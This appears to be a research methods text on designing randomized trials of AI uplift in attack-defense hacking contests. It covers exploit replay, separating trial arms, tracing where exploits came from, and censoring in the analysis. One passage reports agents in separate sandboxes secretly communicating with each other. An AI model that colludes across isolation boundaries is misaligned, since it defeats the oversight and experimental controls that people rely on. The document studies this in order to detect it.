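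Such an exercise doesn't test whether teams would choose to search the traffic, because they know that the recording contains an attack. In a live game, they could spend that time looking for new flaws instead. Teams in the twelve-service design still face that choice on the services with captures, and the researcher can compare how soon each arm patches after its first exposure. This comparison is less controlled than the separate exercise, since the arms may face different attacks and some teams will have patched before anyone attacked them. If defense under live attack is the trial's main outcome, the organizers should release captures for every service and measure how well teams find flaws on their own in another game.

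## Separating teams, games and services by trial arm

To keep exploits from crossing between the arms while still letting teams read every capture, organizers have to change when the teams meet, whom they meet or which vulnerabilities they can attack.

### Finding flaws before the network opens

The hour at the start of ENOWARS and RabaCTF (2026) when the network is closed is a solo discovery phase, because no team can receive a rival's exploit yet. An hour is enough to find some flaws, since the ENOWARS organizers warn that teams have exploited easy ones as soon as the network opened. In an ordinary game nobody records which exploits each team had ready by then, but a trial can do so by having teams submit every working exploit to the organizers before the network opens.

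*Git-based CTF* (Wi, Choi and Cha, 2018) describes a classroom game that has most of the software a trial would need. An exploit in the game is a program that takes a target's address and prints the flag. Students encrypt the exploit before submitting it, and a script tests it on a copy of the service containing a random flag. To identify the flaw, the script also runs the exploit against several versions of the service, each with just one of the planted vulnerabilities. If the exploit works on only one version, it must use that version's flaw. The team under attack could also decrypt the exploit in the class, but only the organizers should hold the key in a trial.

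The checking has to be automatic. At the 2008 iCTF, 39 teams emailed their exploits to about ten organizers, who were soon overwhelmed, and their slow replies prompted teams to send even more emails (Childers, Boe and colleagues, *Organizing Large Scale Hacking Competitions*, 2010).

An exploit submitted before the opening is the team's own discovery, unless someone shared it outside the game. But the length of the phase before the opening affects the result. Suppose half the teams with AI find a flaw within one hour, half the teams without AI find it within three hours, and each team's chance of finding it in any given minute stays constant while it searches.

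| Length of solo phase | Found with AI | Found without AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 21% | 29 points |
| 2 hours | 75% | 37% | 38 points |
| 6 hours | 98% | 75% | 23 points |
| 12 hours | Nearly 100% | 94% | 6 points |

The researcher should therefore fix the length of the phase in advance, using the working times from the pilot, and record whether and when each exploit arrives. Teams also need points for submitting exploits, because otherwise some will spend the phase patching. If teams run their own machines, the organizers can send out the machine images encrypted and release the key at the start, as *Ten Years of iCTF* recommends, so that nobody begins early.

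A solo phase misses every flaw that takes longer than the phase to find. Once the network opens, a team's new exploit may again be copied from captured traffic. The live game is still useful for studying defense, although it will differ from a normal one because many teams will start with exploits and patches ready.

### Playing separate games

Organizers can also assign AI to whole games at random, so that either every team in a game has it or none does. Teams without AI then never face an exploit that AI helped write.

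Teams still replay exploits within each game, however, which can magnify the difference between the arms. In the earlier ten-team example, AI's 3-point effect on discovery became a 12.4-point gap between games where every team had AI and games where none did.

Separate games also require many more teams. Teams in the same game can copy the same exploits, so their results resemble each other, and ten of them provide less information than ten unconnected teams. The intracluster correlation (ICC) measures this resemblance. It is the share of the variation in results that lies between games rather than between teams in the same game. To allow for it, researchers multiply the number of participants they would otherwise need by the design effect, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives as

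1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC,

where *m* is the number of teams in each game. With ten teams per game and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. Eighty teams in eight games therefore carry about as much information as 80 / 3.7, or 22, independent teams.

A correlation of 0.3 would be high in education research, where most values lie between 0 and 0.20. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for training delivered by site or program. But teams in a hacking game can replay each other's exploits, which could make the correlation much higher. If all ten teams could copy perfectly, they would succeed or fail together, the correlation would be 1, and the whole game would count as one observation.

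The next table shows what 80 teams are worth in games of different sizes if the correlation stays at 0.3.

| Arrangement | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent teams |
|---|---|---|
| 8 games of 10 teams | 3.7 | 22 |
| 16 games of 5 teams | 2.2 | 36 |
| 20 games of 4 teams | 1.9 | 42 |
| 40 games of 2 teams | 1.3 | 62 |

Small games use the teams more efficiently, but they don't represent replay in a large tournament well, because in a two-team game a copier can attack only the team that wrote the exploit. Making the games bigger adds little statistical information. Eight games of 20 teams involve twice as many people as eight games of ten, but are equivalent to only 24 independent teams instead of 22.

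The required sample sizes are discouraging for anyone planning a trial on a normal budget. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 30% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 90 independent teams per arm. If teams play in games of ten and outcomes within a game have a correlation of 0.3, the requirement rises to about 335 teams, or 34 games, per arm.

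With very few games, even a perfect result may not be convincing. Suppose three games have AI and three don't. There are 20 ways to choose which three get AI, so if every game with AI scores higher than every game without it, a two-sided test based only on the random assignment gives a p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. With four games per arm, there are 70 ways, and the same result gives a p-value of about 0.03.

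All the games should run at the same time and use the same services. As Childers and colleagues note, players discuss the flaws online once a contest ends, so organizers can seldom reuse a service. If later games used new services, the researcher would have to separate the effect of AI from differences in the services' difficulty.

### Randomizing games first and teams second

If either all teams or no teams in each game have AI, a researcher can't measure how much teams without AI gain from rivals who have it. Two-stage randomization adds mixed games. The researcher first randomly assigns each game a share of teams with AI, say 0%, 50% or 100%, and then randomly chooses which teams in the 50% games get it.

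Jiang, Imai and Malani (2020), in *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects*, work out the statistics of such designs and apply them to a trial of public health insurance in India. Researchers randomly assigned each of 436 villages a share of 90%, 70% or 50%, then offered insurance to that share of its households, chosen at random. Comparing households with the same offer in villages with different shares showed how their neighbors' insurance affected them.

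For an attack-defense trial, the comparisons are as follows. The last column gives their sizes in the ten-team example.

| Comparison | What it estimates | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Teams with and without AI in the 50% games | Direct effect | 1.5 points |
| Teams without AI in the 50% games and in the 0% games | Spillover onto teams without AI | 5.9 points |
| Teams with AI in the 100% games and in the 50% games | Spillover onto teams with AI | 5.0 points |
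| All teams in the 100% games and in the 0% games | Effect of giving everyone AI | 12.4 points |

Estimating the direct effect takes the fewest games because both arms play in the same ones. An unusually easy service helps both arms, so the advantage cancels when the researcher subtracts one arm's result from the other's. The spillover comparisons are between different games, so differences between those games don't cancel.

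Suppose again that games have ten teams and a correlation of 0.3, and that the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation (about 23 percentage points for a success rate near 30%). Detecting the direct effect then takes about 9 mixed games, if each game's peculiarities affect both arms equally. A more cautious formula by Jiang and colleagues, which doesn't assume this, gives 24. Detecting the spillover onto teams without AI takes about 26 mixed games and 26 games without AI. Adding 26 games with AI for everyone brings the total to 78 games and 780 teams, nearly ten times as many teams as played at CyberChallenge.IT 2026. These figures are approximations, and are slightly optimistic when the number of games is small.

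Smaller spillovers are impractical to detect. Detecting the 5.9-point spillover in the example would take more than 200 games of each kind. Averaging each team's results over several services would reduce the number of games needed, because the average varies less than success on a single service.

The method assumes that nothing passes between games. To calculate the uncertainty, Jiang and colleagues also need to assume that only the number of rivals with AI matters, not which rivals they are. This second assumption is doubtful in a hacking contest, where giving AI to one very strong team could supply the whole game with exploits while giving it to a weak team might supply none. Balancing the games by the teams' past results would reduce this problem.

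### Giving the arms different vulnerabilities

A copied exploit also fails if the next target doesn't have the same flaw. Organizers must decide how different to make the programs, because a change that stops a recorded request from working may leave knowledge of the flaw just as useful.

PicoCTF, a puzzle contest for schools, gave teams different versions of some puzzles in 2014, usually with new flags and constants. Burket, Chapman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions* that this makes a copied answer useless but doesn't stop teams from sharing their method. Geleta's *Generator of Vulnerable Web Applications* describes software for attack-defense games that keeps a service's core logic but randomly changes its interface names and the location of each vulnerability, so that each flaw needs a different exploit. A script that only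 resends recorded traffic would fail against such a service, but a player who understood the recorded attack might still look for the same kind of flaw elsewhere.

The best evidence on how much difference is enough comes from university exams. *How Much Randomization is Needed to Deter Collaborative Cheating on Asynchronous Exams?* (Chen, West and Zilles, 2018) studied a course of 425 students who took computerized exams on different days, so early students could tell later ones what to expect. It identified students as likely cheaters if their practice before the exam concentrated suspiciously on problems that were on it. These students outscored the rest by about 13 percentage points when everyone got the same problem with different numbers, but by only 2 or 3 points when the computer picked each student's problem from a pool of two or four.

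The exam results support the same conclusion as picoCTF's experience, that changing the details is a weak defense against people who can adapt what they copy. The comparison is imperfect because a student with a tip still has to solve the problem, whereas a captured exploit is a finished solution.

Superficial changes could also bias an uplift trial. If AI is good at adapting exploits, these changes will mostly stop teams without AI. In the earlier case, AI raised discovery from 30% to 50%, and equal copying at a rate of 60% left a measured gap of 8 points. If the organizers then rename everything, copying might fall to 50% among teams with AI and 10% among teams without. Success would then be 75% with AI and 37% without, a gap of 38 points, which is almost twice the true effect on discovery. Renaming would have reduced replay in both arms but made the estimate less accurate.

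Planting different vulnerabilities is safer, but it breaks a basic rule of the game, which is that a team learns about its rivals' services by studying its own. Wi and colleagues solved this by giving every team a different program and publishing all the source code. Each attacker then has to study a separate program for each opponent.

In 2020, OOO ran a private instance for each pairing of attacker and victim. This kept a team that crashed a service from disrupting other teams, but it didn't stop replay, because every instance ran the same program. Team B could record team A's exploit and use it through its own connection to team C.

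Trial organizers could keep this arrangement but have each team attack a different version of the program. Team A would attack version A on every opponent, and team B would attack version B. If B recorded A's exploit and sent it to C, the exploit would reach version B, which doesn't have the flaw it targets. This blocks direct replay between all teams, but in a ten-team game each team would have to defend nine versions of every service.

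Two versions of each service, one for each arm, are more manageable. Each team defends both, and exploits can pass between teams in the same arm but not between arms, so the arms behave much like two separate games on one network. Replay within an arm still magnifies that arm's advantage, and the researcher has to treat each arm's five teams in a game as a cluster.

Adding new vulnerabilities to existing services takes far less work than building new services. Hulin, Davis and colleagues estimate in *AutoCTF* that designing, building and testing a challenge for an attack-defense game costs about $25,000. They used software to insert flaws into two small existing programs. Each version took about an hour to make, plus several hours to confirm that the flaw was exploitable. At five hours each, 50 versions would take 250 hours.

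Teams that receive two versions of a program can compare them to find the flaws. To prevent this, Hulin and colleagues added decoy bugs that crash the program but can't yield a flag, so players must work out which differences matter. Knowledge of the base program also carries over between versions, which is harder to prevent. Some players said each new version was quicker to analyze than the last. Wi and colleagues also criticize the inserted flaws for following a fixed pattern, which could help a team recognize the next one.

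### Balancing unequal versions by rotation

Different vulnerabilities are rarely equally hard to find, and even small changes can affect difficulty. A picoCTF puzzle asked students to decrypt a message encrypted with a random key. One of its 100 versions happened to have a key of zero, which left the message unencrypted. Right answers outnumbered wrong ones by more than two to one on that version, while wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about ten to one on the others.

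Testing the versions on isolated teams would catch large differences like this. To handle smaller differences, organizers can run two games at the same time and swap the versions between the arms. Suppose that without AI, 60% of teams find the flaw in version 1 and 40% find the one in version 2, that AI adds 10 percentage points to each, and that no team copies another's exploit.

| | Teams with AI | Teams without AI | Gap |
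|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 70% (version 1) | 40% (version 2) | 30 points |
| Second game | 50% (version 2) | 60% (version 1) | −10 points |
| Average | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

Each arm gets each version once, so averaging the two games gives the right estimate of AI's effect, although either game alone would mislead. If AI helped more with one version, the average would still give its mean effect on the two. With several services, organizers can also rotate within a game, giving the AI arm the easier version of some services and the harder version of others. They should assign the versions at random and use enough services that one poorly matched pair of versions doesn't determine the result.

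### Replacing rivals with scripted opponents

Teams are separated most completely when each one plays without rivals. The 2008 iCTF gave each of its 39 teams a private copy of the same four-machine network and used firewall rules to keep the teams apart. Yu and colleagues' penetration-testing trial also used private copies. With this design, no team can replay a rival's exploit, and teams' results are independent. The 30% to 50% comparison then needs about 180 teams in all, compared with about 670 in separate games of ten.

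Scripted targets must also be private. In 2009, Childers and colleagues replaced the networks with 1,024 simulated web users, and 56 teams competed to attack them. The first team to compromise a user could take all the money in that user's bank account. Teams also competed for places in the search engine that led users to their pages. In a trial with such rules, teams with AI could lower the scores of teams without it by taking the money or search places first, even if nobody copied an exploit.

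The organizers could script attacks as well as targets. They could send every team the same attacks at the same times, hidden in ordinary traffic, and measure how soon each team blocks them. These attacks should use flaws that the scripted targets don't have. Otherwise teams could copy the exploits and earn attack points with them.

A scripted opponent doesn't respond to the team it faces. It won't patch a hole after losing flags or try something new when an attack fails, so the trial loses much of what makes a live game a good test. AI agents like those in the matches run by Sanz-Gómez and colleagues could be more responsive, and each human team could play privately against a copy of the same agent. But an agent may play well in one match and badly in the next, so each team should play several matches, and the organizers should keep the same model and settings throughout. Scripts can also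 fail. In 2009, the software was overloaded and the simulated users visited teams' pages less often than planned, which left teams with fewer chances to attack. Organizers should log how many chances each team received.

### Checking that the separation holds

All these designs assume that exploits have no other route between teams. PicoCTF could test part of this assumption because it gave teams different versions of some puzzles, and a team that submitted a flag from the wrong version had probably copied it. Burket and colleagues found that only 0.8% of the flags submitted for these puzzles were copied, but 14% of teams had submitted at least one copied flag. Sharing was most common among teams from the same school. A trial should therefore place teams from the same school or club in the same arm, and in the same game if the arms play separately.

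Organizers can use the same check by making every flag unique to its game and looking for flags that appear in another game. This reveals shared flags but not shared exploits or advice, so organizers should also ask players afterwards what they heard from other teams, without penalizing them for their answers.

AI agents need checking for contact between teams as much as people do. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had been communicating (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Before a trial, the organizers should leave a harmless marker in one environment and try to retrieve it from the others. They should give each team its own AI account, with no memory or storage shared with other teams, and log the agents' outgoing connections throughout play.

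### Choosing between the designs

| Design | What it blocks | Main cost | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo phase with lodged exploits | All replay before the network opens | Misses flaws that take longer to find | Does AI help teams discover flaws in a fixed time? |
| Separate games | Replay between arms, but not within a game | Many games, all at the same time | What changes if everyone has AI instead of no one? |
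| Two-stage randomization | Replay between games, but not between arms in mixed games | Dozens of games for spillover | How much does AI help its users, and how much does it affect their rivals? |
| Same flaw with changed details | Unchanged replay only | Cheap, but may favor the arm that adapts exploits better | How well do teams adapt a copied exploit? |
| Different flaw for each arm | Direct replay between arms | Extra flaws, rotation and two versions to defend | Does AI help when teams can copy only from their own arm? |
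| Different flaw for each attacker | Direct replay between all teams | As many versions as teams | Does AI help teams discover flaws during live play? |
| Private instances of the same program | Disruption between teams, but not replay | Many running copies | None alone, but it supports the other designs |
| Private scripted opponents | All replay between teams | Opponents that don't adapt | Does AI help against a fixed opponent? |

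## Tracing where each exploit came from

Organizers who withhold captures or keep the arms apart still need to check that no exploit leaked. When teams can read their traffic, the trial's result may depend on distinguishing the exploits teams discovered from those they copied. Organizers should classify each team's first success on each vulnerability. Later successes add little information, because a team that has an exploit can run it hundreds of times.

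### The records to keep

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The organizers' full capture | What each team sent to the others, and when | Whether anyone read it |
| Log of captures delivered to each team | The earliest time a team could have read an attack | Whether the team opened the file |
| Flag submissions | That a team held a flag, and whose it was | Which exploit obtained it |
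| Exploit code with version history | That a working exploit existed by a certain time | Where the idea came from |
| Workstation recordings | Which files and programs people had open | Conversations, phones and paper notes |
| AI transcripts | What the AI received, did and produced | What people did without the AI |

All these records need the same clock. If a laptop's clock runs 15 minutes slow, an exploit written on it 10 minutes after exposure will have a timestamp 5 minutes before the exposure. The organizers should set every machine from one time server and log each machine's clock error at the start and end of play.

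Version histories need an extra check because Git, the usual program for tracking changes to code, takes the time of each change from the author's own computer, and the author can set it to anything. The teams' machines should therefore send every saved version to the organizers' server, which records when it arrives. Saving automatically every few minutes also preserves rough drafts, which may be the only evidence that a team was already working toward an exploit before a rival used it against them. The upload system that the Overseers Collective proposed would also give reliable times, but only for exploits that teams considered ready to use.

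Researchers should keep their own copies of everything. Order of the Overflow published a database of about 1.7 gigabytes and a file of every recorded exploitation from the 2019 DEF CON finals, but later hosted fewer files because heavy downloading had made storage too expensive.

Trial organizers can easily add a requirement that players write a short explanation of each exploit. MITRE, a US research organization, asks teams in its student contest to validate each captured flag by describing the attack. A player who has only replayed recorded traffic may struggle to explain why the exploit works. But a good explanation doesn't prove that the player discovered the exploit, since someone who copied it can study it afterwards or ask an AI to explain it.

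### AI transcripts as evidence

A transcript can settle where an exploit came from when network traffic can't. It may show an agent reading the service's code and pointing out a missing check an hour before anyone attacked the team, or a player pasting a captured request into the chat and asking for a script that repeats it. The most reliable parts are the logged actions, such as the files the agent opened and the commands it ran. The AI's own account of how it found a flaw is weaker evidence. If the AI already had a captured attack in its context, that attack may have influenced it, even if it credits its reading of the code.

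An exploit's origin is hard to trace when one agent continuously reads new captures and also searches the code for flaws. Once a working exploit arrives in the traffic, anything the agent later finds in the same part of the service may have come from that capture. Organizers can reduce the problem by requiring separate agents for traffic and code, with no shared memory, and by logging every message between them. This restriction would make the AI less useful, so it suits a study of discovery better than a study of overall performance.

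Only teams with AI have transcripts, which can bias the comparison. Suppose each arm makes 20 discoveries, but transcripts and other records confirm 18 in the AI arm, while records in the other arm confirm only 12. A researcher who counts only confirmed discoveries will report a large benefit from AI where none exists.

Researchers should base the main classification on records that both arms have, such as captures, version histories and workstation recordings. Reviewers should see these without knowing which teams had AI, so someone else must first remove the parts of the recordings that reveal AI use. Researchers can then use the AI transcripts to check how often the reviewers classified the AI arm's exploits correctly.

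### Classifying a first success

*Identifying the vulnerability.* A team that copied an exploit for one flaw in a service may still have written its own exploit for another. To find which flaw an exploit uses, the organizers can run it against versions of the service that each contain one flaw, as Wi and colleagues did in their classroom game. An exploit that works on none of these versions may use a flaw the organizers didn't plant, or need two flaws together, so somebody has to examine it by hand.

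To establish when each team was exposed to an exploit, the organizers look for the first incoming attack that used the same flaw, then check the delivery log to see when the team could read it. They should test incoming attacks on a private, unpatched copy of the service, because an attack that failed against a patched machine may still contain a working exploit. A stolen flag is not enough to establish exposure, because with the stealth ports that Order of the Overflow offered in 2021, a team could lose flags all day without receiving the traffic from those attacks.

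Reviewers compare the team's payload, the data an attacker sends to the service, with every exploit for the same flaw that the team had already received. They first set aside parts that have to change, such as addresses, login cookies and order numbers. The most informative matches are in choices that the flaw doesn't dictate, such as an odd username, a pointless request for the help page or a spelling mistake.

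How much a match proves depends on how often independent exploits match. Suppose a reviewer initially considers replay and independent work equally likely, and 90% of replays match closely. The probability of replay after a match is then as follows:

| Independent exploits that match as closely | Probability of replay after a match |
|---|---|
| 5% | 95% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% |

The last row might describe a flaw as simple as the one in wdub, and the middle row might describe teams that use the same AI model. The pilot should include isolated teams with AI and isolated teams without it, so that it can supply these percentages.

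Coincidental matches also become more likely as the number of comparisons grows. If a team has received five unrelated exploits and each has a 5% chance of matching by coincidence, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A match then raises the probability of replay to 80% instead of 95%.

To look for evidence of prior work, the organizers run the last version of the team's code from before exposure against an unpatched copy of the service. If it yields a flag, the team had its own exploit. If it only crashes the service, the team had found a symptom of the flaw but hadn't built an exploit. Workstation recordings can fill gaps in the version history, for instance by showing a player testing the attack by hand.

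These steps lead to four classes:

| What the records show | Class |
|---|---|
| The team had a working exploit before exposure | Own discovery |
| The exploit appeared after exposure and differs from a received one only in the parts that have to change | Replay |
| The exploit appeared after exposure, and the team built it from a received one with changes of its own | Adapted replay |
| The records are missing, conflict or fit more than one explanation | Undetermined |

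When independent matches are common, a payload match alone is not enough to put a success in the second class. Reviewers should also look for a sign that the team used the capture, and choose "undetermined" if they find none.

Some teams will finish an exploit shortly after exposure without opening the capture. Such an exploit is not a replay, but it comes too late to count as the team's own discovery. Reviewers should mark it as undetermined and note the reason, so that the analyst can treat it differently from a case with missing records.

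Two reviewers should classify each case separately under rules fixed before the trial. Both may make the same mistake, so cases with known answers test their accuracy better than agreement does. These cases could include exploits written by isolated pilot teams and exploits that other pilot teams were asked to build from recorded traffic.

### When the payload and the history disagree

Consider an invented case in which team C attacks a shop service using a flaw that lets customers read each other's orders.

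| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12 | C saves a script that takes a flag from its own copy of the shop | Organizers' code server |
| 11:05 | A attacks C with an exploit for the same flaw | Organizers' capture |
| 11:20 | C receives the recording of A's attack | Delivery log |
| 11:26 | A player on C opens the recording | Workstation recording |
| 11:31 | C takes a flag from B, sending A's requests with a new address and login cookie | Organizers' capture |
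| 11:32 | C submits B's flag | Submission log |

C had a working exploit for this flaw before exposure, although the payload C later sent plainly looks like a replay. C sent those requests five minutes after opening the recording, and they include an account name that A made up. But the version history contains a script that C saved 68 minutes before exposure. The organizers run that script on an unpatched copy of the shop and get a flag. They then repair only the flaw in question, and the script stops working.

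C's success therefore counts as own discovery. C may have held its exploit back so that nobody could copy it, then used A's version because A had already revealed that one. The organizers should still record that C took the flag with a payload copied from A. C gets full credit in a study of discovery, but the copying matters in a study of how replay affects the score.

Slightly different evidence would change the answer. If the 10:12 script had listed only C's own orders, the success would be a replay. If C had kept the script on a laptop and sent it to the organizers at 11:40, the time on the file would prove little, and the case would be undetermined unless a workstation recording showed the script running before 11:20.

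### Attributing attacks in the 2013 finals

Software can compare far more payloads than human reviewers can. Nunes, Kulkarni and colleagues (2015), in *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises*, tested whether it could also identify the team behind each attack in the 2013 DEF CON finals. They extracted about 10 million attacks from the organizers' recordings of twenty teams. For each, they stored the sender, the target, the service, the time and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the payload changes. They also counted how often each byte and processor instruction occurred.

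When several teams used an identical payload against the same target, Nunes and colleagues called the attack deceptive, because the payload no longer identified a single team. Just under 35% of the unique attacks were deceptive. Repeated attacks by teams that were not the first to use a payload made up almost 90% of all attacks. These teams may have been replaying exploits just to get flags, without intending to deceive anyone.

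The 35% figure is a poor estimate of the replay rate and could be too high or too low. Exact hashing misses every adapted replay, even one that changes only a username, and it counts an exploit that generates a random username as new each time it runs. The dataset contains about a million unique exploits, or 50,000 per team, which is more than any team writes in one contest. But Nunes and colleagues describe no step that removed harmless connections or failed attempts. Without one, two teams that sent the same test message to a service would count as sharing an attack.

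They then trained several kinds of software to predict which team had sent an attack, using the first 90% of the attacks on each target for training and the last 10% for testing. The best method was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It was right 37% of the time, compared with 5.3% for a random guess among the 19 possible attackers. Most of the errors involved payloads that several teams had used.

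To reduce this confusion, the researchers removed some teams' attacks from the training data:

| Attacks kept for each payload | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 0.37 |
| Those of the most frequent user | 0.40 |
| Those of the three most frequent users | 0.42 |
| Those of the earliest user | 0.34 |
| Those of the most recent user | 0.36 |

They chose three users after trying several numbers and don't mention using separate data for that choice, so 0.42 may be slightly too high. Results also varied widely between targets, which the averages don't show. Keeping only the earliest user's attacks raised accuracy from 0.30 to 0.57 for one target but lowered it from 0.48 to 0.16 for another.

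The correct answer in this test was always the team that sent the attack, so the 0.34 doesn't show that the earliest user is a poor guess for the inventor. Suppose team A invents an exploit and uses it ten times, and teams B and C then copy it and use it a hundred times each. The next attack will probably come from B or C. Software trained only on A's attacks will answer "A", which correctly identifies the inventor but usually not the sender. Trial organizers already know from the network address who sent each attack, and these results don't help them work out who wrote the exploit.

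A follow-up, *Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* (Nunes, Shakarian and colleagues, 2016), used logical rules to narrow the list of suspects before applying the random forest. Some rules always applied, while contrary evidence could override others. The first version cut the list from 19 teams to an average of 5.85, although the shorter list included the true sender in only about 66% of cases. Accuracy rose to 50%. A later version kept more suspects by adding teams that copied at similar speeds, and its accuracy reached 62%.

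If several teams had used a payload, one of the software's rules excluded the first team to use it. That makes sense for predicting who will send a much-copied exploit next, but a trial that used the rule to find an exploit's inventor would rule out the most likely candidate.

The follow-up's timing data are more useful for a trial. Nunes and colleagues measured how long each team took, on average, to use a payload that another team had used first, and found that some teams were much quicker than others. They grouped teams by these delays, with one group for delays under 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes). A trial could measure the time between a team's exposure to an exploit and its own success, then check whether that matches the team's usual copying speed. A match would support other evidence of replay but couldn't replace it, because a team that copies quickly can also make its own discovery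 soon after exposure.

Scoring in 2013 also affected which teams received exploits. Legitimate Business Syndicate (LegitBS, 2013) explained that teams with many points were the most rewarding targets but were also more likely to copy an attack and use it themselves, which gave attackers a reason to avoid some strong teams. As with stealth ports, teams with AI might therefore receive fewer exploits to copy, so the organizers should compare how many exploits reached each arm before interpreting how often each arm copied them.

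Nunes and colleagues planned to run their own contest and record data from the players' machines as well as the network. These data would help show whether a team discovered an exploit itself, which their first two studies couldn't determine. A working exploit on a team's machine before the team was exposed to it is evidence of discovery that network traffic can't provide.

### Putting markers in exploits

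Organizers can make some copies easy to recognize by having each team include a harmless marker in its attacks, such as a random string in a part of the request that the service ignores. If team A's marker appears in an attack by team C, C almost certainly copied A's payload or got it from someone who had. Eight random letters and digits give about 2.8 trillion possible markers, so a match is very unlikely to happen by chance.

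Organizers could learn more by using a different marker for each combination of attacker, target and round. Suppose A attacks B in round 40, B replays the exploit against C, and C replays it against D. If nobody changes the marker, C's attack on D still carries the one from A's attack on B, even if A later also attacked C. The organizers can then reconstruct the chain instead of assuming that C copied A directly. They could insert the markers automatically if they ran the exploits themselves, but adding text would break some exploits that depend on an exact length or layout.

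Exploits sometimes contain accidental markers, such as the arbitrary values that Lechtik and Grossman found in Buckeye's tool or the made-up account name in C's attack on B. These are harder for a copier to notice than an official marker, but they are weaker evidence because two authors might choose the same value.

A missing marker does not prove that an exploit was developed independently. A careful copier can compare two attacks, see that a string changes without affecting the result, and remove it. An AI asked to turn a captured attack into a clean script may also remove the marker, even if nobody intended to hide the copying. Deliberate oddities, such as an unnecessary request, may survive light editing but not a rewrite by a person or AI that understands the exploit.

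Markers are therefore likely to reveal more copying in one arm than the other. Suppose 20 teams in each arm copy an exploit, and the marker survives in 16 copies by teams without AI but only 6 by teams with AI. A researcher who treated every unmarked exploit as a discovery would wrongly credit 14 discoveries to the AI arm and 4 to the other. Researchers should use markers only to confirm replay, because a copied exploit may no longer contain its marker.

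If only attacks contain markers, victims can find exploits sooner by searching for the markers, so the organizers' own checks should carry similar strings. A team might also insert a rival's marker to cause confusion. The organizers can detect this if the team had never received traffic containing that marker. Otherwise, they need the version history to tell a planted marker from a copied one.

### What a rebate claim can reveal

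Captures and delivery logs show when a team could have read an attack, but not when it noticed one. A rule introduced at the 2026 DEF CON finals offers a way to narrow that gap. Georgia Tech, which had nine participants on the winning team, reports that teams could earn back part of the points for flags stolen from them by recovering those flags from recorded network traffic. Its account of this "rebate mechanic" doesn't give the size of the rebate, the deadline for claims or the proof required.

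A similar rule in a trial would produce a timestamped record of each claim. Suppose a team receives a capture at 14:00, claims a stolen flag from it at 14:09 and first uses the same exploit at 14:40. The team must have found the flag in the capture at least 31 minutes before it attacked, so it probably knew where to find the exploit. This makes replay more plausible, but the organizers still need to check the team's earlier work, because the team may have built its own exploit before 14:00.

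A team that attacks before claiming the rebate may still have copied the exploit. For example, it could have read the exploit at 14:05, used it at 14:40 and claimed the rebate at 15:10. A claim gives only the latest time at which the team could have become aware of the theft, so a late claim is not evidence that the team discovered the exploit independently. A team that never claims may have missed the theft, or the attacker may have disguised the flag.

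Automation weakens the evidence further. Kevin Stevens, a player on the winning team, built and maintained a service to manage rebates. If such a service searches each capture and files claims on its own, the claim shows when the software found the flag, and perhaps nobody on the team looked at the attack. If AI makes these services easier to build, teams with AI will file claims earlier even when their players notice attacks no sooner than players on other teams. A trial should therefore require each claim to identify the connection and state whether a person or a program filed it, and then compare the claim with the workstation recordings.

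Patches can also help date when a team knew of a flaw. Lunge Technology's archive of the Cyber Grand Challenge lists which systems replaced which services in each round. A patch that closes only one flaw is good evidence that the team knew of that flaw by then. A general defense, such as a filter that blocks all unusually long messages, isn't good evidence because a team can install it without knowing of any particular flaw.

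The rebate also encourages the behavior the researcher is trying to trace, because it rewards teams for searching their traffic for stolen flags, which is the first step in replaying an exploit. It also gives attackers another reason to disguise the flags they take. In a trial of discovery, the harm would probably outweigh the benefit of the extra dates. The rule fits better in a trial of defense or reuse, where the organizers want every team to read its traffic and need to know how soon each one does.

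## Estimating the effect of AI when some exploits were replayed

After reviewers classify each team's first success, the researcher must use those classes to estimate the effect of AI. In a hypothetical game, six teams have AI, six don't, and the researcher tracks one vulnerability. All six AI teams and five of the other six eventually exploit it, a gap of 17 percentage points. Tracing shows that four of the AI teams discovered the flaw themselves and two replayed a rival's exploit. Of the teams without AI, one discovered the flaw, three replayed an exploit, one succeeded by an undetermined route, and one never scored.

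If only own discoveries count, the AI arm has four out of six and the other arm has one out of six, a gap of 50 percentage points. If the undetermined case in the other arm was also an own discovery, the gap is 33 points.

### Why deleting the replays is not enough

Both figures count a team that copied an exploit as one that would never have found the flaw, but a team that copied in hour two might have found it independently in hour four. Dropping the copiers from the analysis is worse, because it would leave only four AI teams, all of which found the flaw, for a discovery rate of 100%.

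Medical researchers have a standard way to handle a search that was cut short. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains it for cancer studies, where some patients are still alive when the study ends and others lose contact with it. These patients' survival times are "censored", which means the researcher knows that they lived at least until a certain date, but not how much longer. The analysis uses their information up to that date.

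In the game, the event of interest is a team discovering an exploit on its own, and observation ends when the team is exposed to a rival's exploit. If a team receives a capture containing a rival's exploit after two hours, the researcher knows only that the team searched for two hours without success, not what it would have done next. Observation ends even if the team never opens the capture or fails to copy the exploit, because a later success no longer counts as the team's own discovery.

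An AI uplift trial has already used censoring, though not for copying. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave laboratory tasks to 153 novices, about half of them with AI. For the main outcome, they counted everyone who finished, regardless of what happened during the trial. For time to success, they censored people who withdrew or broke the protocol, which in effect estimates what would have happened if those people had stayed and followed it. In the cell culture task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average, and that difference was significant.

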